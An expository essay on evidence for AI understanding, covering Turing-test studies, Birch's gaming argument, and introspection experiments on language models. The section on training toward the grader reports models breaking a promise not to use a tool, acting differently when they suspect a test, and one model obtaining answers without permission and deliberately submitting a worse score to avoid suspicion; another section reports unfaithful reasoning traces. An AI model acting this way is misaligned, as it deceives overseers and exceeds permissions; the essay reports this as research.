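Even if Block's machine could never exist, it shows that no amount of good conversation logically guarantees understanding. The arguments that meaning can't be learned from text also fail to prove their conclusion, because each assumes either that meaning requires reference or that nobody can acquire reference through other people's words, and a reasonable person can reject either assumption. Training on text alone therefore doesn't logically rule out understanding.

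According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers surveyed by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that further thought experiments won't settle the matter, and that researchers should study whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This is sound advice if understanding means having an ability or an inner model. But it won't satisfy someone who, like Searle, thinks a program could do everything right and still understand nothing, since no result from a test or probe could count against that view.

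## Conversation as evidence, and what training on human text does to it

The best-known test of a machine's mind is a conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, it would have to be found by something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman he knows only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the place of one of them, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

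In the version now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. Turing reasoned that if we can't tell them apart, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that he didn't claim passing would logically guarantee thought. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. The usual standard today is 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

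### Modern runs of the test

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a simplified Turing test in which each interrogator talked to a single partner for five minutes and then said whether it was a person. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, the older GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, in 22%. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time.

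An interrogator with only one partner can call everybody human, which can raise the machines' scores. Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore returned to the original design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human.

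The researchers gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the plain set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the longer set, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine over the real person.

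| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When given a character to play, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human over the real person almost three times out of four, and LLaMa (from Meta) was picked about half the time. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% again, and ELIZA 17%. The extra time didn't make the two language models easier to identify.

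Other versions of the test gave broadly similar results. *Who are you?* describes a public game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They guessed correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of those where the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran the test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and local culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This met the pass criterion the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges.

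Speech may be harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogues, and human judges classified 73% of them correctly. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task, and the best reached 63%, so replacing the human judges with a model would have made the test less accurate.

### What the judges went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the five-minute, three-party games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went, though some just said they could tell.

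Interrogators also misread response times. One interrogator in the 2024 study was completely certain that his partner was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa. The partner was GPT-4, and the researchers had added the delay to keep the models from answering at superhuman speed. Another was completely certain that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow.

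A witness could do better by knowing or understanding less, or by pretending to. In the three-party study, one of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something interrogators expected a machine to know. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

The pass rates also suggest that the Turing test doesn't measure understanding. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its rate from 36% to 73%, although it can't have learned anything about the world from being told to act introverted. With plain instructions, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which understands nothing. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between the pass rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 is the more capable model.

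Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win with simple tricks alone, because in the three-party game it has to seem more human than the real person it is up against. They have a point. Interrogators who caught ELIZA in 2024 mostly complained that its replies were unnatural and ignored the context, so a program that can't follow a conversation will usually lose. But following a conversation is a low requirement, and once a program meets it, the result depends on how well the witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness matches what people expect of humans and don't expect of machines. That would also explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than humans. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because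 they made mistakes as a person would.

### Seeing a mind in fluent text

Outside the laboratory nobody is trying to catch the machine out, and people seem to credit chatbots with minds quite easily. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that its language model LaMDA might have feelings, even though he knew it was a program. Freire and colleagues call this reaction "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They argue that coherent, responsive language triggers the impression of a mind behind it, and that knowing the speaker is a computer may not prevent this.

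The habit is much older than chatbots. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a short film of moving triangles and circles described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire and colleagues also describe a study by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found various interpretations. The answers varied with the participants' own beliefs. East Asian participants who were more inclined to see spirit or life in objects credited the robots with more thought, while Western participants with the same inclination credited them with more emotion. The participants were judging robots rather than chatbots, but differences of this kind must come from the observers. Turing was right to distrust polls on this question, because the results depend mostly on who is polled.

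The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object to grouping language models with ELIZA. They argue that the impression that ELIZA is saying something fades quickly once you talk to it, but that with a language model the impression survives a long conversation. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance could simply produce a stronger illusion. Both points seem right. An impression that survives extensive probing is better evidence of understanding, but only if the probing would have exposed a system that lacked it.

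### The gaming problem

Whether probing would expose such a system depends partly on what it has learned about the people probing it. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, starts with a much simpler case, the robotic patients that a project at Imperial College London built to make human expressions of pain when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how much force to use. A visitor who didn't know this might believe that people were torturing sentient robots. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a human, but it is no evidence of pain in these robots, because their designers programmed them to make it.

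Nobody at Imperial College meant to fool the visitor. In an essay excerpted by YFile (2023), York University's news site, Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews likewise say that gaming doesn't require any intention to deceive. Birch applies the idea to sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. A system can show any single sign of feeling without having the feeling.
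2. Researchers who study animals deal with this by looking for many different signs, which are much more likely to occur together in an animal that feels than in one that doesn't.
3. This works because animals have no information about the signs that researchers look for.
4. A language model does have this information, since its training text is full of people describing their feelings and judging other people's. It has had the opportunity to learn the signs.
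5. It may also have an incentive to show them, if convincing people serves a goal that its training or instructions have given it.
6. So when a model shows all the signs, there are two competing explanations, and collecting more signs of the same kind won't decide between them.

Birch compares this to greenwashing. A company that knows what customers take as evidence that it cares about the environment can supply that evidence without changing how it makes its products. A leaf on the packet, a recycling pledge and a picture of a forest may all come from the same marketing department, in which case they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

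Birch describes the second explanation as one in which a system knows what people find persuasive and has the goal of persuading them. His argument doesn't require that goal, though such a goal makes the problem worse. The robot patient has no goals, and a model that simply continues text the way people write it will produce signs of feeling whether or not it has goals.

Birch thinks that even if a model kept returning to its own feelings whatever anyone asked it, the best explanation would be a hidden instruction or some goal that the talk about feelings served. It is then hard to imagine anything a model could say that would count as evidence of feelings. Birch accepts this and wants researchers to look for signs in the model's inner workings, which it can't fake so easily. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's proposed consciousness test instead tries to prevent faking by questioning a system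 that hasn't learned how people talk about consciousness.

### What gaming does to the numbers

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to work out how much evidence gaming destroys. Bayes' rule in its simplest form is:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of AI systems of some kind understand what they write, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of those that understand can give a good explanation when asked, while only 1% of the others can. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 1 = 90, so one good explanation raises the odds to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1. The examiner should then be about 91% confident that the system understands.

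Now suppose that developers train all the systems on text full of good explanations, and 90% of *both* groups can give one. The ratio falls to 90 ÷ 90 = 1 and the examiner's confidence stays at 10%. It may be easier to picture a thousand systems:

| | Understand (100) | Don't understand (900) | Share of good explainers that understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 90 explain well | 9 explain well | 90 of 99, or 91% |
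| After the training | 90 explain well | 810 explain well | 90 of 900, or 10% |

The explanations may be word for word the same in both rows, and the systems that understand are no worse than before. Good explanations have stopped being evidence of understanding only because systems that don't understand now give them too.

Even partial gaming weakens the evidence. If 30% of the systems that don't understand could explain well, the ratio would be 3 and the examiner's confidence would rise only to 25%. Three independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 27 and raise it to 75%. Looking for many signs works this way with animals. But if the same training produces all three signs together, the second and third add nothing to the first, and the examiner's confidence stays at 25%.

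An examiner needs to know how often a modern language model without understanding would pass. Nobody knows this, because people don't agree on which models lack understanding. In the 2024 Turing test, interrogators judged people to be human 67% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, a ratio of about 3. This ratio would be useful if ELIZA were typical of systems that don't understand, but ELIZA, unlike modern language models, never learned anything from human text.

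### Giving up points to avoid pain

One response is to watch what models choose instead of asking them what they feel. Some animals will put up with worse temperatures to get better food, and researchers treat flexible trade-offs like this as some evidence that the animals feel pleasure and pain. Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, adapted the method for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024).

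The researchers asked each model to pick 1, 2 or 3. They told it that it would get that many points and should try to get as many as possible. They then added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and varied the pain's strength from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, they told the models that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They tested nine models, 50 times at each level. In a control that mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

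With the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the threatened pain was low and gave them up once it passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however slight it was. Keeling and colleagues think this may come from safety measures. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, on the grounds that it wouldn't encourage self-harm even hypothetically.

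The researchers only described the pain in writing, and the model answered with a digit. A person playing the same game on paper, with no electric shocks involved, might also choose 2 when the pain is described as "excruciating", because that is obviously what someone facing it would do. Keeling and colleagues consider two readings of the trade-offs. The models may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to mimic human choices, without being motivated by it themselves, or the representation may actually motivate them. The researchers don't decide between these readings, and say that even the second wouldn't establish that the models feel anything.

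Birch's gaming argument supports the mimicry reading. People have written a lot about avoiding pain, and more about avoiding severe pain than mild pain, so a model that had only learned to continue such text would make the same trade-offs. Asking a model to make a choice instead of describing its feelings removes the most obvious kind of gaming, but the choice is still text the model can predict from human writing.

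The experiment may be better evidence about understanding than about feeling. To imitate the way people weigh pain against points, a model needs some graded idea of how much each level of pain matters. That is a small piece of understanding in the model sense, even if the model feels no pain. The models' mistakes are also evidence about what they understand. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of trials when the pain was "extremely intense" but hardly ever when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models hadn't registered that "excruciating" was meant to be the worst level, which would be a failure to understand the word.

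### Playing a character

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when it was given a character to play. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, has argued that it is useful to think of chatbots in general as characters that a language model plays, since the model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* draws on Wittgenstein's later work to ask whether it could ever make sense to talk about consciousness in the case of such characters, which Shanahan calls "mere" simulacra of human behaviour (the quotation marks are his).

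The account explains why what a model says about itself is poor evidence. When GPT-4.5 plays a 19-year-old and mentions its classes, we learn what a 19-year-old would say. The helpful assistant people usually talk to is also a character, so when it says it is delighted to help, we learn that helpful assistants in its training say such things.

Role play can also hide abilities, although examples in which conversation makes models look better than they are get most of the attention. For the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen instructed the models not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. An interrogator who asked such a model to multiply two large numbers and got "lol no idea" would have learned nothing about whether it could.

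The objection that a chatbot is only playing a role is strong against its claims about its feelings, but much weaker against evidence of what it can do. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing any surgery because a scriptwriter supplied the lines, whereas a model has no script for most of its conversations. If it plays a doctor and gives sound answers about a patient whose combination of symptoms nobody has written about, the model must be able to work out those answers, whatever character it is playing.

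### Training toward the grader's approval

A model can learn from human text what people find convincing, and later training gives it an incentive to use what it learned. In that training, a person, another model or a program scores the model's answers. The training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which is usually close to what the developer wanted but not identical.

A model trained with a grader could get better at the task or at working out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they produce the same answers whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while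 OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the researchers can see whose preferences the model follows.

In one test by Højmark and colleagues, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. When they repeated the test with a version of o3 from earlier in the same training run, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 78. The later version acted as if it cared much more about the grader.

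These versions of o3 came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they aren't the model the public used. The experiments tested honesty and coding style, not understanding. Still, they show that the incentive in Birch's argument exists for at least some models and can grow during training. A model that has learned to reason about what its grader will reward has an incentive to sound as if it understands, particularly on subjects where the grader can't check.

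Such a model may also notice that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that when a user's preference conflicted with a grader's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and did what the user wanted. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An examiner who takes such a model's answers at face value, good or bad, could misjudge it. But a model needs some understanding of human checkers to guess what will look suspicious to them.

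### From feelings to skills

Birch's argument is about sentience, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to understanding. An actor can imitate grief perfectly without feeling it, but imitating a skill across enough new cases is very hard to distinguish from having the skill. Someone who "imitates" landing a plane can land one if he gets an unfamiliar aircraft onto the runway every time, in weather he has never flown in.

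How much gaming matters therefore depends on which sense of understanding is meant. The argument applies in full to the experiential sense. A model can write movingly about losing a parent because thousands of bereaved people have done so, and its essay is no evidence that it grasps loss as they do. Jones and Bergen found a hint of this in their three-party test, where questions about human experiences were among the least effective. They suggest that love, or the feeling of wind on your face, may be easy for models to write about because people have written so much about them.

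Whether conversation is evidence of understanding, in the ability sense, depends on what the examiner asks for. Defining a term, giving the standard explanation and saying "I see what you mean" are displays of understanding. They are very weak evidence in a modern model, because it can reproduce them from the human text it was trained on. Open-ended performance is harder to fake. Suppose a user spends an hour planning the seating for a wedding with a model, mentioning feuds, divorces and a deaf uncle as they come to mind, and the model keeps every new arrangement consistent with all of them. It can't have copied the answer from its training text, because this family isn't in it.

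A system without understanding would need some other way of getting such things right. Block's lookup table is one, but nobody could build it. A more serious possibility is shortcuts, methods that happen to work on the cases tried but fail on others. So performance is fallible evidence too, but collecting more of it can help in a way that collecting more displays doesn't, because the same training can produce all the displays. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of systems that understand can do a certain new task, and 10% of those that don't can do it by a shortcut. Success raises the examiner's confidence that a system understands from 10% to 50%. If a second task is so different that the first shortcut doesn't help with it, and the same rates apply, success on that task raises the confidence to 90%.

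The model sense falls in between. Success on varied new tasks makes it more likely that a system has an internal representation of the subject, since that would be an efficient way to produce the right answers. But success doesn't show what the representation is like, or whether several partial methods together produce the answers instead.

The distinction between display and performance no longer holds when the only test of success is whether a person likes the answer. The user with the wedding plan can check whether the feuding cousins are at separate tables. But if she asks why a friend has stopped replying to her messages, she may never find out whether the answer was wise or merely plausible. Training toward people's approval can mislead most on questions like this.

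## What models say about themselves

If you ask a chatbot whether it understands a proof, it will usually say yes, and if you ask how it solved an equation, it will describe the steps. Both answers are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about what it knows, thinks, feels or is doing. We normally believe people's self-reports because nobody else seems to know better.

Psychologists have reasons to be less trusting, many of which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, passers-by picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often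 explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, without realising they are doing this.

Language models are trained on human text and have learned which causes sound plausible, so the gaming problem applies to their self-reports too. A self-report is evidence only if it depends on what it reports.

### How models explain their reasoning

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. In an example that Anthropic researchers described in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by running two processes in parallel, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

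When a model correctly explains how to add by carrying digits, its explanation is some evidence that it knows the schoolbook method, but no evidence that it used that method. An examiner who believed the explanation would expect mistakes such as forgetting to carry, but the model might make quite different ones.

Researchers can test explanations more systematically by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In the remaining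 cases, the models usually gave other reasons for the answer.

Both are early-2025 models, so the rates may be different now. If a model writes that it followed the professor, it very likely did, since we have little reason to expect a false report. But we learn almost nothing if it doesn't mention the professor, because the models usually didn't mention the hint even when they used it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that several methods of supervising AI assume that the stated reasoning is the real reasoning.

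### What developers train models to say

Some self-reports come more or less directly from the developer. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to. The model didn't learn this by examining its own architecture, and training could also have taught it to say something false.

The effect of training on a model's answers matters most for questions about its inner life. Suppose one company trains its assistant to say "I understand how you feel" and another trains the same network to say "I'm only predicting words". The answers differ because of the companies' choices, so a denial is no more reliable than a claim. vgel.me's *qwen introspection*, a blog post about a small open model, says later training "convinced it that it's not able to introspect", and uses indirect methods because the model is always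 likely to answer no when asked directly.

### What would count as looking inward

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense.

Privileged access requires a model's report about itself to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the model's input. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) compare it to hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to go by your face or what you say.

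Aoki and colleagues also describe an apparent success that did not meet this condition. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues then asked a model for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. It was judging the temperature from the text it had written, and a different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

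The other condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from an internal representation about another internal state, such as a representation that "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network crosses a threshold. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.) The rule could be right every time, and an outsider who saw only the text couldn't match it. But it would fail this condition because, like a smoke alarm, it would react to a state without thinking about it.

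Without the requirement of second-order computation, almost anything a model does would count as introspection. A model uses its own activations when it decides that a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. But a system that works like an alarm can produce the same reports as one that really monitors itself, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation. They suggest looking for weaker signs, such as whether the model also uses the information for something else, like hedging an answer.

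Researchers have found it hard to show even that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the input words, and it predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the models did. Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. Aoki and colleagues tested this more strictly by having the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and giving it a score based on its activations each time, so it couldn't raise the score by changing what it wrote. Across four models and three sets of sentences, they found only small and inconsistent effects.

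### Predicting and explaining their own choices

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested privileged access by comparing a model with a well-informed outsider. The researchers asked models how they would respond to a prompt, for example whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. They could then check the answer by giving the model the prompt separately. Models predicted their own responses poorly until they had further training on 30,000 examples, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

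The researchers then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. GPT-4o was the stronger model, so it should have predicted better if the examples contained all the useful information. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions changed with it. The method failed on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

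This is decent evidence of privileged access, but it may not involve much self-knowledge. The model could work out its answer internally and then check whether that answer is even, just as a person can predict whether he would laugh at a joke by telling it to himself. Binder and colleagues propose this mechanism themselves, and Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't require second-order computation.

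A study of grammar had a more negative result. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence is grammatical and treat the answer as evidence of what they know about the language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether this works for models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They could measure which sentence a model preferred directly, from the probability it assigned to each, and they could also ask it which one was correct.

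The 21 open models tested were mostly right about grammar, both in what they said about sentences and in the probabilities they assigned to them. But what a model said matched its own probabilities no better than it matched those of a very similar model, so asking the models about grammar didn't reveal anything particular to each one. A model that says "I know this sentence is wrong" can therefore be right about the sentence without reporting on itself, even though the statement seems to do both.

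Reports about motives are closer to what Nisbett and Wilson studied. Singh and colleagues recount that in 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, each with randomly chosen preferences that were never stated in the training data. When asked how much weight it gave each feature, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. It couldn't have worked out these answers from common sense, because the preferences were random.

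Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models whose workings they could examine. One character they used is Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine and has hidden preferences about things like noise and price. Fairly early in training, the largest model's choices fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of those preferences were poor (0.25). Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but by the end their descriptions tended to be the opposite of the truth.

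Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much a model uses the same internal components to make its choices and to describe them. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of use, models that described their choices accurately averaged 0.34, and inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. This is some of the best evidence that an accurate self-report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. However, the task was very artificial, and a model may be unable to explain its choices, as the early model was when it bought washing machines much as Gregor would.

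### Injecting a thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, went further by putting a known state into a model and asking about it. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average for other words leaves a pattern that stands for bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and that he will do so on some trials.
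3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials he adds the bread pattern to its activations while it reads the question and answers.
4. Another model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, names the right concept and reports the injection before mentioning the word.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check that the injections didn't just make the model say yes to everything.

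The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. A "yes" is therefore at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A "no" provides almost no evidence, because the model also misses most real injections. In one trial where "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

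Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through an internal route rather than through the model reading its own output. His fourth requirement, that the model internally represent the state *as* a state, is close to second-order computation. He says he hasn't directly shown such a representation. He also warns that the colourful parts of the replies may be invented. When Opus 4.1 detected "constellations" and added that Orion had appeared vividly in its processing, the experiment supported only the detection and the topic.

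Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that reply, it tended to answer that it had meant the word. This answer apparently depended on the earlier activations, but it was false because the model had never chosen the word.

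### Noticing that something is odd

A model that reports an injection might have detected the injection itself, or only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's design, the injection and the unusualness always occur together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a condition they call "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model, for example, that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything related to it. They tested five open models, because only Anthropic can inject patterns into Claude.

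Four of the five models often mistook these prompts for injections when they could only report an injection or nothing. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Only the prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection when its activations were unaltered as when they were altered. Two larger or newer models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's original pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of hits, but they also mistook manipulated prompts for injections.

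The two-option version is a little unfair to the models, since a prompt that insists on sushi does in a sense put a thought there, and "injection" was the closest answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, but the models still failed. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B labeled real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. It also said that nothing had happened on 55% of trials with a manipulated prompt, even though the manipulation was in the text. This suggests that it failed partly because it had trouble following the task, and not only because it lacked insight into its own activations.

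If models notice only that something is odd, they should often be wrong about what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this by injecting 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected the injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on where in the network it was made, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials.

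Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Someone who dimly sensed the concept of justice might guess "law" or "fairness", but would have no obvious reason to guess "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

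Naming the injected word correctly is weak evidence too, because the injection itself makes the model likely to say that word. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluator wrote the beginning of the model's answer, up to "The thought is about the word". For one model, "lightning" was about the 19,000th most likely next word without an injection, and the most likely once the lightning pattern was added. Lindsey's rule that detection must come before naming doesn't solve this problem, since a model could notice something odd, say yes, and then say the word only because the injection made it likely.

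Injections also made the open models agree with strange claims. With one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it detected a feeling of having hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is genuine. Their findings may not apply fully to Claude, which they couldn't test.

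### The signal and the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that some parts of Gemma-3-27B promote "no" as the default answer, and that other parts suppress this default when they respond to an injection. The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials appears during later training, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before this later training, the model said yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection.

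Later training can also hide the ability, so when a model says "I don't detect anything", that can be partly a trained habit. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the pattern of activity associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of three smaller models at one of ten words, or at none, and asked the models where the change had occurred. They scored only the first token of the answer. The models picked the right word between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One small group of components, the "gate heads", affected whether the model reported a change, and another, the "router heads", helped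 select the location. When the researchers redirected the router heads to another word, the models most often named that word instead. The models' reports therefore had an identifiable internal cause, which the researchers could change to make the reports false.

An injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model can learn to report where it was made without any general ability to inspect itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance, at 11.1%. By the end of basic training, the model had reached 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence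 37.2% of the time.

Some models don't report changes to their own internal workings. Ferrara altered the workings of eight open models from seven families and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet a probe detected the changes with 75% to 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tried this, so the information was there. In one model, it affected the model's confidence in its answer but not the answer itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for artificially induced "pain" states. These changed how models behaved, but the models hardly ever reported them more often than in matched controls.

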